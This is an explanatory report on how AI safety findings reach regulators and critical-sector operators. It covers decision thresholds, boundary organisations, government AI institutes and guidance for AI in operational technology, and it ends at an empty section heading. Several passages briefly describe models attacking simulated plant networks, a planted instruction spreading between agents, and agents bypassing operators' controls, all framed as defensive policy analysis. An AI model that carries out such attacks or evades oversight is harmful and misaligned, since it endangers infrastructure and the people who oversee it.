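# How AI safety research becomes usable advice for regulators and critical sectors

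## What it takes to turn a safety finding into a decision

AI safety science is research that measures what AI systems can do, how they fail or can be misused, and which safeguards work. Universities, AI companies and non-profit groups do much of it, as do government AI institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). These institutes study and test advanced AI and advise government, but usually have no power to regulate. Much of the research consists of evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI system can or will do under stated conditions.

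Most of the people who could act on the results work outside AI safety research. They supervise or run critical sectors, the industries and services whose failure would seriously harm the public, such as energy, water, health, finance and telecoms. A water regulator has to decide what to require of its companies, and a hospital has to decide what software to allow on its wards. Many of these bodies have nobody on staff who could run or critique an evaluation. Governments, scientists and charities have set up partnerships to connect them with researchers, and turning a published result into a decision takes a good deal of work.

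### From finding to decision, and back

Suppose researchers test a new frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models at the time, on a cyber range, a simulated computer network where people can safely attempt and score attacks. In some runs, the model gets from an office computer to the controllers that would open and close valves.

That is a finding, and producing it is the researchers' job. The finding holds for one version of the model, with certain tools and a certain number of attempts, against a test network built with particular weaknesses and perhaps with no defenders watching. These conditions are the first details people leave out, and by the time the result reaches a board paper it may have been reduced to "AI can hack a water plant".

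Somebody then has to work out what the finding means for one sector. This includes whether a real company's operational technology (the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and signals) has the same weaknesses as the simulated one, and whether an intruder would set off an alarm. Company engineers and the sector's regulator know most about this, though they may pay a consultant to do the job. But the engineers cannot tell which details of the test would change its result, and the researchers do not have the plant's network drawings, which the company has good reason to keep secret. This is probably the step most likely to have nobody responsible for it.

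If the finding is relevant to the sector, someone must list what the company or the regulator could do about it and what each option would cost. The options might include cutting the link between office and plant networks, paying for monitoring, replacing old controllers, or waiting a year. Policy officials do this work in government, and risk or engineering teams do it in a company. Researchers are badly placed to help because they rarely know the prices, so they end up with recommendations like "Operators should strengthen their defences", which are too vague to cost or reject.

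A recommendation picks one option and gives reasons. It normally comes from staff close to the person deciding, who leave out much of the uncertainty because a busy reader wants a clear answer. This step is unusually visible in medicine, where health-care bodies can use Evidence to Decision frameworks to lay out the criteria, the evidence and the reason for each judgment. *Developing Evidence to Decision Frameworks and an Interactive Evidence to Decision Tool* explains that readers elsewhere can then reconsider a single judgment for their own circumstances.

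A minister, a regulator's board or a company's directors make the decision, and they weigh the finding against other demands for money. They don't have to use the science as the researchers intended. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024), a comment piece from a London policy institute, argues that the promise of scientific exchanges on AI safety depends on how their findings get into concrete policy. It adds that policymakers can co-opt, reframe or even blame "independent" experts to suit an agenda.

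Engineers, suppliers and inspectors carry out the decision, sometimes long afterwards and on a smaller budget. They may install something different from what the recommendation assumed. For example, a rule to separate two networks may gain an exception for the contractor who services the pumps remotely. Researchers could learn from feedback which of their results mattered and what they should have measured instead. But providing that feedback is seldom anyone's job, and without it the next evaluation may well address the same question as the last.

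In practice, people skip steps and return to earlier ones. The chain can also be divided into more steps (an account of central government alone can have eight stages).

### The line a result has to cross

Decision-ready advice names a decision, the options, their likely effects and the uncertainty, and it reaches the decision-maker in time. The example of an invented water company shows why each part is needed.

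A control would cost a company £2m a year and would prevent an incident costing £100m. On average, it saves more than it costs only if the chance of that incident in any one year is above 2%, because 2% of £100m is £2m.

Directors will buy the control only if they put the chance above 2%, so a test result matters to this decision only if it can move their estimate across that line. A result that raises the estimate from 1.5% to 2.5% changes the decision, while one that doubles it from 0.3% to 0.6% does not, however alarming it looks as research.

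The company can also estimate how much the test is worth. Suppose its initial estimate is 1.5%, and the test has a one in four chance of raising it to 4% and a three in four chance of lowering it to about 0.67%. (Weighted by their chances, the two results average 1.5%, as they must.) Without the test, the company doesn't buy the control and faces an expected loss of £1.5m a year. With the test, it buys the control for £2m in the bad case and faces an expected loss of about £0.67m in the good case, an average of £1m. The test is therefore worth up to £0.5m for that year. A test that could only move the estimate to between 1.1% and 1.9% is worth nothing to this company, because no result would lead it to buy the control, though the test may be excellent science and useful to someone with a different threshold.

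This calculation is crude. It assumes that the control always works; if it stops only half of such incidents, the threshold rises to 4%. It also assumes that the company cares about average losses and could survive a bad year. An evaluation can't provide *p* directly, because a cyber range measures what a model can do to a given network, while *p* also depends on who would try and how often. Even so, a rough threshold helps researchers choose what to measure. If every plausible result leaves the company on the same side of it, they would do better to measure something else. Timing matters too, because a result that arrives a month after the board has fixed its budget may come too late to change the decision.

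### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

People also ignore research that does bear on their decision. The best-known account of why comes from studies of environmental and agricultural advice. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, looked at water management in the United States, international farm research, El Niño forecasting and North Atlantic fisheries. They concluded that information needs the three attributes in the title if people are to use it. The journal version, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), made the idea widely known. *Volcano alert level systems*, which applies it to eruption warnings, says that more than 30 case studies support it.

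*Credibility* is whether the user finds the information scientifically plausible and technically adequate. Users often cannot check this themselves, so they judge by who took part, how the work was done and whether the organisation has been right before. For example, a water company that has never heard of the laboratory behind a test will want to know who else trusts the laboratory.

*Salience* is relevance to the user's decision, at the right time and on the right scale. Farmers deciding when to plant need to know when the rains will come, which a forecast of how much will fall doesn't show. Cash and colleagues describe a failure of salience in the Global Biodiversity Assessment. It addressed questions that held little interest for its main audience, the countries that had joined the UN biodiversity convention, and they largely ignored it.

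*Legitimacy* is whether the user sees the process as fair and respectful of their interests and circumstances. In the early days of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments, participants from developing countries began to question why it included so few scientists and viewpoints from their countries. A small water company might feel the same about security guidance written by experts from the four largest companies.

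A surplus of one attribute does not make up for a shortage of another. According to *From regional climate models to usable information*, information is usable when it has *enough* of each. Improving one attribute can also weaken another. Involving decision-makers in the research improves the questions, but outsiders may suspect that politics has tainted the answers. Excluding decision-makers reduces that suspicion but makes the questions worse. One way to manage this is to involve users early and leave the analysis to experts. In the US National Assessment of climate change, regional groups of users helped set the questions, and experts then did the analysis in a more closed process.

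The scheme is more useful as a list of questions to ask beforehand than as an explanation of failure afterwards. Cash and colleagues say that each attribute has a threshold, which varies by issue and over time, but they do not claim to know where the thresholds lie. After any failure, one can therefore find an attribute that fell short.

### From the loading dock to the boundary organisation

Scientists who attend only to credibility tend to follow what Cash, Borck and Patt (2006) call the "loading dock" approach. They finish a product without asking users what they need, then trust that someone who needs it will come and collect it. *Countering the 'loading dock' approach to linking science and decision making* opposes this approach and compares how El Niño forecasters in the Pacific and in southern Africa connected their science to people's decisions.

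The International Research Institute for Climate Prediction (IRI, 2013), which produces such forecasts, reached the same criticism from experience. It says climate information went unused mainly because producers had not put it in the terms people use to make decisions, and because the institutions around the users discouraged new practices. The institute's remedy was to start from the problem, together with local partners, and then tailor the information.

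Better writing can't fix an institution that discourages people from acting on a safety finding. For example, a plant manager who would take the blame for an outage caused by a new control, but not for an attack that nobody foresaw, has a sound personal reason not to act on the report.

The "loading dock" approach, in which researchers publish a technical report and leave users to do the remaining steps, can work for a large bank with its own AI security team. The criticism of this approach fully applies to a rural water company with two IT staff, which can't do those steps itself.

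If dialogue is the remedy, it needs a host, such as a boundary organisation, which sits between science and policy and steadies the line between them by answering to both. Guston (2001), in *Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, starts from what sociologists call boundary work, the continual negotiation over what counts as science. He notes that some blurring of the line can make for more productive policy, but it also risks politicised science, or politics that mimics science. Guston, Clark and colleagues (2000), in *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, give three criteria for a boundary organisation: it offers both sides the chance to make things that each can use, such as a shared computer model; people from both sides take part, usually with professional mediators; and it has a distinct line of accountability to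 each.

The US agricultural extension service is a good example of this. A county educator turns research from the state's agricultural college into practical guidance for local farmers, and takes the farmers' problems back to the scientists. The college employs the educator, but an elected county committee helps set the programme and can recommend hiring or firing. On the High Plains, where irrigation is draining a huge aquifer, educators brought farmers and scientists together to work on crop and groundwater models. The models needed realistic inputs from the farmers and hydrology from the scientists to be both relevant and sound.

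The Health Effects Institute (HEI) is a closer parallel to AI, because the regulator and the industry distrusted each other's science. In the late 1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the car makers were fighting over emissions standards. An official and an engine-company executive persuaded each side to pay about $3m for an institute that neither would run. HEI says its funding is still typically balanced between the two. The sponsors state their research needs and approve appointments to the board. The board then acts independently and appoints the committees that choose and oversee the studies. A separate review committee writes a critique of each finished study, which HEI publishes with the investigators' report.

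*Air Quality Standards*, a mid-1980s report by GAO, Congress's auditors, found that both EPA and industry officials considered the institute's work credible, objective and of high quality. EPA rated at least 44% of the research as highly relevant to current regulatory questions. In 1993 the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the institute and found that its research was of high quality but lacked relevance and timeliness. The founders had carefully designed the institute to satisfy two opposed sides, which earned it credibility but did not ensure salience. The institute later widened its board and its research agenda, partly in response.

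Being accountable to two sides does not guarantee an organisation's survival either. The Office of Technology Assessment, which analysed technical questions for the US Congress, answered to a board drawn from both parties and had a reputation for neutrality. A new Republican majority abolished it in 1995, mainly to show that it was willing to cut spending. Guston and colleagues offer their cases only as a check on whether the idea is plausible, and leave open whether boundary organisations in fact improve the transfer of usable knowledge.

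### Four roles for a scientist

Individual researchers have to decide what role to take when they talk to a regulator. *The Honest Broker: Making Sense of Science in Policy and Politics* (2007), by the political scientist Roger Pielke, describes four such roles as ideal types.

The pure scientist publishes how the model broke into the simulated network and takes no part in policy. Pielke doubts that anyone can stay in this role for long, given what funders expect. The science arbiter answers decision-makers' factual questions, such as whether the model could still reach the controllers if the company closed one particular connection. Expert advisory committees do this routinely. The issue advocate tries to narrow the choice, often to a single option, and might campaign for a rule requiring every water company to disconnect its plant networks from the internet. The honest broker clarifies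 the options or adds to them. Pielke compares this role to a travel website, which shows people where they could go and leaves the choice to them.

The roles rest partly on different ideas of democracy. A review in American Scientist describes two that Pielke names after James Madison and the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider. In Madison's, scientists are advocates like any others among competing interests, while in Schattschneider's, experts set out the range of options for decision-makers.

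Adding an option can matter more than refining an estimate. The invented water company might also have a partial control that costs £0.3m a year and stops half of the incidents. This beats doing nothing once the yearly chance of an incident passes 0.6%, and the full control beats it only above 3.4%. At 2%, doing nothing and the full control each have an expected cost of £2m a year, while the partial control's is £1.3m. The directors would have done better to look for this option than to work out which side of 2% they were on.

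Pielke regards open advocacy as healthy in a democracy, but he objects to the *stealth* issue advocate, who hides a preferred policy behind a claim to be reporting the science. AI evaluations offer many opportunities for this. For example, "The tests show that companies must disconnect" presents a policy conclusion as a finding, though tests alone cannot support it because it also depends on costs and on how much risk people will accept. Pielke thinks committees do arbitration and honest brokering better than individuals, since one person rarely knows everything relevant to a policy or sees it from every side.

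### Advice, capacity and two kinds of client

A memo that helps the water company's board with one purchase is advice. Capacity building means giving an organisation the staff, skills, tools and contacts to judge such questions itself. For the same company, it might mean training two engineers to read an evaluation critically, giving them time on a cyber range and introducing them to someone at UK AISI they can call. Advice is quicker and costs less per decision, but it may be out of date once the next model is released. Capacity takes longer to build and serves many decisions, though it can be lost if the two engineers leave for better-paid work. It also depends on funding. *Institutional partnerships enable long-term use of Earth observations in water security* describes regional hubs that helped agencies use satellite data to manage water. Long-term use depended on the capacity of the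 host institutions, and local partners often became the ones who could secure regional or national funds after donors left.

Regulators and operators also need different things, even when they agree on every fact. Suppose the invented incident would do a further £300m of harm to customers, which the company would never have to pay for. The total harm is £400m, so for the public the £2m control is worth its cost once the yearly chance of the incident passes 0.5%. At 1%, the company is financially right to decline the control, and the regulator is right to require it. To do so, the regulator needs evidence that holds across dozens of companies and reasons that would survive a legal challenge, while the operator needs to know which cable to unplug and whether the pumps will still run afterwards.

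There are four main views on who should supply all this. The candidates are government institutes that test AI and advise regulators; sector regulators and operators who write guidance together; scientific panels that inform without recommending; and independent intermediaries, who carry knowledge between researchers and decision-makers but belong to neither group. The views differ on whether a bank or utility can learn what to do from tests of a model, such as UK AISI's tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview; whether it is written advice or lasting relationships that change decisions; whether advisers can be independent when others control their access; and whether the capacity lasts and reaches those who lack it.

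## Government institutes that test AI and advise regulators

The first of the four views is that the state should employ the scientists itself. The UK has done this since November 2023, when it founded what is now UK AISI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in their opinion piece *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that ten other countries, including France and Japan, now have similar organisations. The British, Australian and American institutes all test models, but they differ in whom they serve and how much they publish.

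### Why put the testers inside the state

A government institute can get a model before its public release. Most university researchers get it on release day, at the same time as anyone who might misuse it, and publish their results later. A tester with a few weeks of early access can tell the developer what to fix and tell ministers what to expect. A few weeks may be long enough for a water company to close a remote connection, but it is far too short to replace old controllers.

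The state also has secret intelligence that universities lack, including much of the best evidence on who would attack a network and how often. The invented water company, for example, should buy its £2m control once the yearly chance of an incident passes 2%. Suppose the new model raises an intruder's chance of success from 10% to 50%. If one company in twenty faces a serious attempt each year, the chance of an incident rises from 0.5% to 2.5%, and the company should buy the control. If only one in a hundred does, the chance rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, and it should not. The test result is the same in both cases, so the decision depends on the number of attempts, which an intelligence agency may be able to estimate.

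Some institutes have links to the national security community. Australia's AI Safety Institute works with the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, and some of UK AISI's policy and operations staff come from national security backgrounds. Outsiders can't easily tell how much secret material reaches the people who design the tests.

A private testing firm whose customers are AI companies has a reason to keep them happy. Staff at a government institute are instead paid by the state and answer to a minister, who can take their findings to other departments or ask Parliament to change the law. One team can also serve many regulators. It would make little sense for the regulators of water, banking and medicines each to hire people who can run a cyber range, and there are probably too few such people for that.

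### From a developer's agreement to a published result

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has more than 100 technical staff. It gets access to unreleased models by agreement with developers because, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, it has no legal power to make companies share them. The institute says it also sees enough of how companies develop their models to support their safety decisions. It has a separate memorandum on research with Google DeepMind.

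Staff test models before and after launch. They examine, for example, how much a model would help someone carry out a cyber attack, how well the developer's safeguards prevent misuse, and whether people could keep control of a model whose goals did not fully match theirs. The institute wrote its own evaluation software, Inspect, which anyone can use. A test in Inspect has three parts: a set of tasks, a way of running the model on them (with or without tools such as a web browser), and a rule for scoring what the model does. Another team can repeat the test, or change one part and see how that affects the score.

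The developer can act on the results fastest because it can change the model or its safeguards before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through this kind of testing, but that count does not show how many the companies fixed or whether any company delayed a release because of one.

The institute also briefs ministers and officials in the UK and allied governments. Much of this happens in private, but when the institute wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November 2026, his office published the four-page letter the next day (AI Security Institute, 2026). Burnham quoted it to a parliamentary committee. The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* that the institute was "highly uncertain" but believed AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability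 to oversee and control them. 10 Downing Street reported in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said the institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting.

Few scientific advisers get that much attention. It is unclear what the letter changed, because a Cabinet committee probably takes longer than a day to arrange. The sentence Burnham quoted describes a risk and its uncertainty but doesn't identify a decision to be made. A prime minister can respond to a warning like that by calling other governments together, but a water regulator can't do much with it.

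Some published results are closer to what a regulator needs. The AI Security Institute has compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. In cyber tests, two recent open-weight models (GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro) performed about as well as leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

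Suppose a developer announces in January that its new closed model can break into a common type of controller, and that only trusted customers may use it. Based on the institute's figures, sometime between May and August anyone might be able to run a similarly capable model without the developer's restrictions. A water company that sets its budget each April would therefore have to act in that April's budget rather than wait for the next year's. This assumes that the gap is the same for breaking into controllers as for cyber skills in general, which the comparison doesn't establish.

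UK AISI helps other bodies mainly with tools, money and expertise. Several national institutes and independent evaluators use its testing software, Inspect, and it has more than £15m for grants to outside researchers. Other governments have also asked for its help. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that Technology Secretary Liz Kendall said many were extremely interested in what the institute could teach them after it tested Claude Mythos Preview in April. In November Burnham offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

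UK AISI says it informs policymakers and allied governments, but it doesn't name sector regulators. It mentions critical sectors only as a research topic, namely how to make society more resilient as those sectors adopt AI. Regulators may get help that isn't publicized. Still, someone has to turn the results of a model test into a rule for pumping stations, and the government designed UK AISI mainly to do the testing.

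Cavanaugh and Camilleri would give the institute a bigger part in that later work. They want it to help set requirements for firms that provide assurance, meaning evidence that a system performs as expected, especially where the system will serve critical infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service could then certify the firms that meet the requirements, and a hospital with no staff able to run an evaluation could hire one of them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that this would go beyond the institute's present remit as a security research body, and that ministers would have to decide to widen it.

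### Australia's hub for existing regulators

Australia designed its institute to support its existing regulators. The government deals with AI largely through laws that apply to any technology, on matters such as privacy, consumer protection, online safety, workers' rights and discrimination. For example, the regulator responsible for a faulty medical device is also responsible when the fault lies in the device's AI. That regulator knows a great deal about devices and hospitals but may know little about AI. The institute, which is part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, is meant to provide that AI expertise.

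Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister responsible for technology, argued for the design in *AI Safety Forum*, a 2026 speech in Sydney. He said that regulators who already understand their sectors can make rules faster. He called the institute a central source of expertise that works closely with regulators "without being a regulator itself".

The institute analyses and tests new AI models and applications, supports regulators and agencies as they respond to emerging risks and harms, and tries to shape AI development, deployment and international governance in Australia's interests. Charlton said it was testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month. It has memorandums of understanding with frontier AI companies, so its testing role is more like UK AISI's than the term "hub" would lead readers to expect.

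The institute also relies heavily on other public bodies. Its technical partners include the Australian Signals Directorate and CSIRO, the national science agency. With support from the institute and British partners, CSIRO leads a project on how people can oversee and verify capable AI systems at scale. This is difficult because a person can check one answer but not the thousands of steps that a system may take while working alone. Charlton said he expected results before the end of 2026.

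A third partner, the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, is working with the institute on risks from many interacting agents, which are AI systems that can make decisions and act towards a goal with limited supervision. Charlton compared the problem to city traffic, where roads can jam even when every driver follows the rules. One firm's agent might negotiate contracts with another firm's agent, which instructs a third to arrange deliveries. An error, a lie or a malicious instruction could pass along this chain without any single firm seeing all of it. The partners are developing a framework to help researchers, policymakers and practitioners understand these risks.

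A regulator who tests AI agents one at a time could miss the risk of a planted instruction spreading between them. Suppose, hypothetically, that each agent sends messages to 20 others, and each recipient acts on the instruction and passes it on 4% of the time. Each compromised agent then compromises 0.8 others on average, and the chain dies out after reaching about five agents in all. At 6%, each compromised agent compromises 1.2 others on average, and the instruction can spread through the whole network. In individual tests, the two types of agent would resist 96% and 94% of attempts, so the regulator would have little reason to treat them differently. Real agents don't choose their contacts at random, so real networks would have different thresholds, but the regulator would still need to know how the agents are connected as well as how each one behaves.

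Australia has also given a separate body, the National AI Centre, the job of turning the institute's findings into practical advice for businesses, organisations and the public. Often nobody is responsible for this work. The Centre does part of it, but general advice on adopting AI is far less specific than advice on a particular plant's controllers.

Neither Charlton nor the institute's description of its own work names a regulator that has used the institute's help. The institute says it "will provide" technical information to regulators, whereas it can already list joint tests it has taken part in. In late May 2026, the government still described the institute as being set up, so the lack of a named case is weak evidence about whether the design works. A good first case would be a regulator that changed a rule or an inspection after the institute's advice and explained why.

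### What the institutes promise each other

No institute can test every model for every risk, and the smaller ones have the most to gain from sharing the work. Governments have signed a series of agreements to share it, but these mostly state intentions.

Australia and Canada signed a memorandum dated 5 March 2026. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources says it covers exchanges of information, joint research on reducing the risks of advanced AI, and support for internationally recognised guidelines on evaluation. The agreement between the UK and Australia followed on 25 May. The department's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) says the two countries aim to share information and expertise on capabilities, risks and good testing practice, research jointly how to measure and manage risks, and support the international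 network of institutes. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* adds that the agreement will "open the door" to staff exchanges.

In October 2026, the UK and Canada renewed a partnership first announced in May 2024. According to the text published in the St Kitts Nevis Observer, the two governments will work on making their AI security standards compatible, so that good practices are recognised and widely used. They will share more information, including sensitive reports through Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. They will also hold regular technical exchanges about frontier capabilities, risks and evaluation methods.

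However, they will only "explore" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, which would probably pass on more skills than anything else in the text. An engineer who spends six months at another institute learns things that never appear in a method paper, such as which results her colleagues distrust. Governments may be slower to promise exchanges because her own institute has to do without her during that time.

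The institutes have completed less joint work than the number of agreements they have signed suggests. The renewed UK–Canada text mentions one completed joint product, a June 2026 call for organisations to act on AI-related cyber risk, issued through the Five Eyes cyber security partnership. The CSIRO project, which has British partners, is still under way. Some knowledge has also moved through recruitment, since Charlton said that the Australian team included people who had worked at UK AISI and Google DeepMind.

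The institutes' international network began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Australia and Canada are founding members and have led its work on risks from AI-generated content. Australia has contributed to several of its joint testing exercises, in which members examined how countries test general-purpose models, how AI performs in different languages, and whether agents leak data, commit fraud or create cyber threats.

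Shared testing methods matter because two careful teams can test the same model and report very different numbers. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of breaking into a test network on any one attempt. A team that allows one attempt reports a success rate of 10%. A team that allows ten, and counts the test as a success if any of them works, reports about 65%, because the chance that ten independent attempts all fail is about 35% (0.9 to the tenth power). Both results are correct, but a bank regulator who sees the first in spring and the second in autumn could easily conclude that the model had become six times as dangerous. The institutes can prevent this mistake by agreeing on how many attempts to allow, which tools to provide and what to report alongside the score.

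In April 2026 Kendall said that the UK would publish best practice on evaluating models at the institutes' next meeting, in July. This promise was more definite than most in the memorandums, because Kendall named a product and a month. But only other evaluators can use such guidance directly. Regulators benefit later and indirectly, when the results they receive are easier to compare.

### The US centre and its changes of mission

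The American counterpart began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and changed its mission. It became industry's main point of contact in government for voluntary testing. Its new mission was to focus on demonstrable national security risks, such as AI assistance with cyber attacks or with biological and chemical weapons, to assess foreign AI systems, and to guard American companies against burdensome regulation abroad.

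The centre has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes a recent executive order that directs agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

Like UK AISI, the centre depends on voluntary cooperation. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities in August 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The centre helps the administration test frontier systems before release, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

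The centre also worked with the company Scale AI to develop DualChem, a chemistry test that Scale released in October 2026. Its 600 questions concern work that could serve a good or a bad purpose, such as synthesising a protein. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* gives results for about 30 frontier models. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose, and whether they answered did not depend on how the risks compared with the benefits. Scale keeps the test data private so that developers can't train models on it, which makes the scores more trustworthy but prevents outsiders from checking the quality of the questions.

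In the same month NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued ten voluntary practices, which the centre developed with the two agencies, for incidents in which an AI agent bypasses its operator's controls during training or evaluation. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, and include checking that a developer has contained an agent before letting the agent resume work. They are unusually close to decision-ready advice because they specify what a particular person should do in a particular situation. That person works for an AI developer, however, so a utility that buys an agent would need a version for its own control room.

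Over the same period the centre stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems, as the Associated Press (AP) reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* in November 2026. In August, members of Congress began asking why. The centre had no permanent leader, and two former officials said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics quoted by the AP feared that political pressure could alter or mute the centre's findings. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

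Supporters of state testers see an advantage in their answering to ministers rather than companies, and a tester close to the president may well get a hearing that one in a standards agency would not. But a bank supervisor in Ohio can't read a report that isn't released outside Washington. UK AISI also works for politicians and has kept publishing so far, but the basic design of such an institute doesn't require it to publish.

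### Can an institute without powers be ignored?

The most obvious complaint about these institutes is that people can ignore them. UK AISI can't make a company submit a model, fix a weakness or delay a release, or make a bank change its software. As Cavanaugh and Camilleri say, it relies on developers' goodwill. That goodwill looked less certain in September 2026, after the White House reportedly asked developers to temporarily withhold new models from the institute.

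Defenders can reply that the institute gets access because it lacks powers. If an inspector could fine a company for the known faults in an unfinished model, the company's lawyers would probably advise handing over only what the law demanded. A tester who can't punish anyone may get to see early versions and the results that worry the company most. Aviation uses the same idea. American pilots can send confidential reports of safety problems to NASA, the space agency, which removes identifying details before sharing them. NASA has no power over pilots' licences, unlike the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates pilots.

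UK AISI's close access to developers is consistent with this reply but doesn't prove it. A company may cooperate because skilled testers find faults it wants to know about, or because it hopes cooperation will make legislation less likely. In the second case, the institute's access would be partly due to legal powers that Parliament might create.

The reply also fails to give a water company any reason to act on the institute's findings, though it gives developers a reason to let the testers in. Someone with powers over water companies has to take up the findings. Australia's design puts the institute next to such people. In the UK, ministers plan to use the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to toughen cyber security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, which could give regulators more ways to act on a test result.

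Developers could become more guarded with an institute that works closely with regulators, depending on the regulator. A water regulator usually has no power over AI developers, so a developer has little to fear if the institute tells that regulator how its model attacked a simulated plant. A regulator that enforces privacy or consumer law might be able to act against the developer. Removing names, as NASA does, would not help much, because so few companies build frontier models that a regulator could probably guess which one had the problem.

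## Regulators and operators that write sector guidance together

A water regulator can already make a company change how it treats and pumps water, without an AI developer's permission. Some people therefore want advice on AI to start with regulators and the organisations they supervise, who would write guidance or test products together and call in AI specialists when needed.

### The case for starting from the sector

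How much harm an AI system does depends on where people use it and what they do with its output. If a language model invents a number in a draft press release, an editor will probably delete it, but in a hospital discharge letter that number could become a patient's dose. Researchers can measure how often the model invents numbers, but they need someone from the hospital to tell them whether a pharmacist would notice the error.

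The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* argues that work on the safety of models is necessary but not enough for hospitals, banks or utilities, because they connect a model to their own databases and software, which can also fail. The foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), built a testing project on this argument. Suppose a hospital tool finds a patient's record, picks out the relevant pages, summarises them and files the summary, and each stage goes right 97% of the time. If the errors are independent, all four stages go right about 89% of the time. Using a perfect language model to write the summary would raise this only to about 91%.

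People in the sector also know how their equipment breaks. A pump engineer knows that stopping a large pump suddenly can send a pressure wave down the pipe and burst a main, which no general test of a language model would reveal. Much of the AI in a plant isn't a language model. It may be a small program that predicts bearing failures from vibration readings, which an institute focused on frontier AI has little reason to test.

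Existing laws also apply to AI, as in Australia's approach, and a water regulator can ask about it on inspections it would make anyway.

Guidance that starts from the sector works less well when the danger comes from outside it, because engineers still need model testers to tell them what a recently released AI model could do to the plant.

### The 2025 guidance on operational technology

The most ambitious example so far is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published on 3 December 2025 for the owners and operators of critical infrastructure. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre. Seven other agencies collaborated: the FBI, the National Security Agency's AI security centre, and the national cyber security bodies of Canada, Germany, the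 Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK.

American officials had tried something similar before. In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA, issued AI safety guidelines for critical infrastructure under an executive order from President Biden. That November it also suggested how AI developers, cloud providers and operators should divide responsibilities, Utility Dive reports. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the department dismissed the members of its advisory committees, including the AI safety board that had worked on the November suggestions. In July 2025 the White House gave the department the narrower task of sharing more warnings about AI security with infrastructure companies.

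The 2025 guidance covers machine learning, language models and AI agents. In it, the agencies use *security* to mean protecting information and systems from interference, and *safety* only to mean preventing physical harm. A tool that is secure against hackers can still be unsafe if it recommends a dangerous pressure setting.

The first of the four principles, "Understand AI", is that operators should know how AI can go wrong in a plant. A model can drift, becoming less accurate as the plant changes and no longer matches the training data. It can also raise so many false alarms that staff stop paying attention, or work so well that staff forget how to run the equipment by hand. The agencies advise operators to train staff to check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses.

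The next principle is that operators should consider whether to use AI in the plant or whether an established technology would do. The agencies give the example of an invented company that wants to predict failures of an industrial generator. The company asks for warnings 30 days ahead, a 25% cut in downtime and a 15% cut in maintenance costs. It also wants few false alarms and limits how much of the network's capacity the tool's data may use. The same principle covers what data leaves the plant and what to demand of suppliers, some of whom now sell equipment with AI built in.

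The third principle concerns governance and assurance. The company should make someone responsible for each stage of the system's life, include AI in its existing security audits, and test the system away from the live plant first. The agencies say that current international AI standards mostly suit office computing, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards that infrastructure requires.

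Under the last principle, operators keep people involved in important decisions, record what the AI does, set limits for safe behaviour and plan how to run the plant without it. The agencies recommend tools that help explain a model's decisions, but say it is an open question whether these tools are good enough for operational technology.

The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments, because they can produce plausible but false information. The agencies also map uses of AI onto the Purdue model, a standard way of dividing an industrial network into levels, from the sensors and valves at level 0 to the business networks at levels 4 and 5. Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they might draft a work order for a repair, perhaps using data exported from the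 plant.

The agencies don't define a "safety decision", though, and whether a decision counts as one depends on conditions in the plant. Running a pump slightly slower to save electricity is an ordinary operating decision when the storage tank is full, but it becomes a safety decision when the tank is nearly empty and a fire has started.

Commentary can misstate even a blunt rule. CyberScoop's *New cybersecurity guidance paves the way for AI in critical infrastructure*, a commentary by Diana Kelley of Noma Security, leaves out a "not" in one paragraph, so the sentence reads as if language models make the safety decisions. The next paragraph quotes the rule correctly.

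### A worked case: pump settings at a water plant

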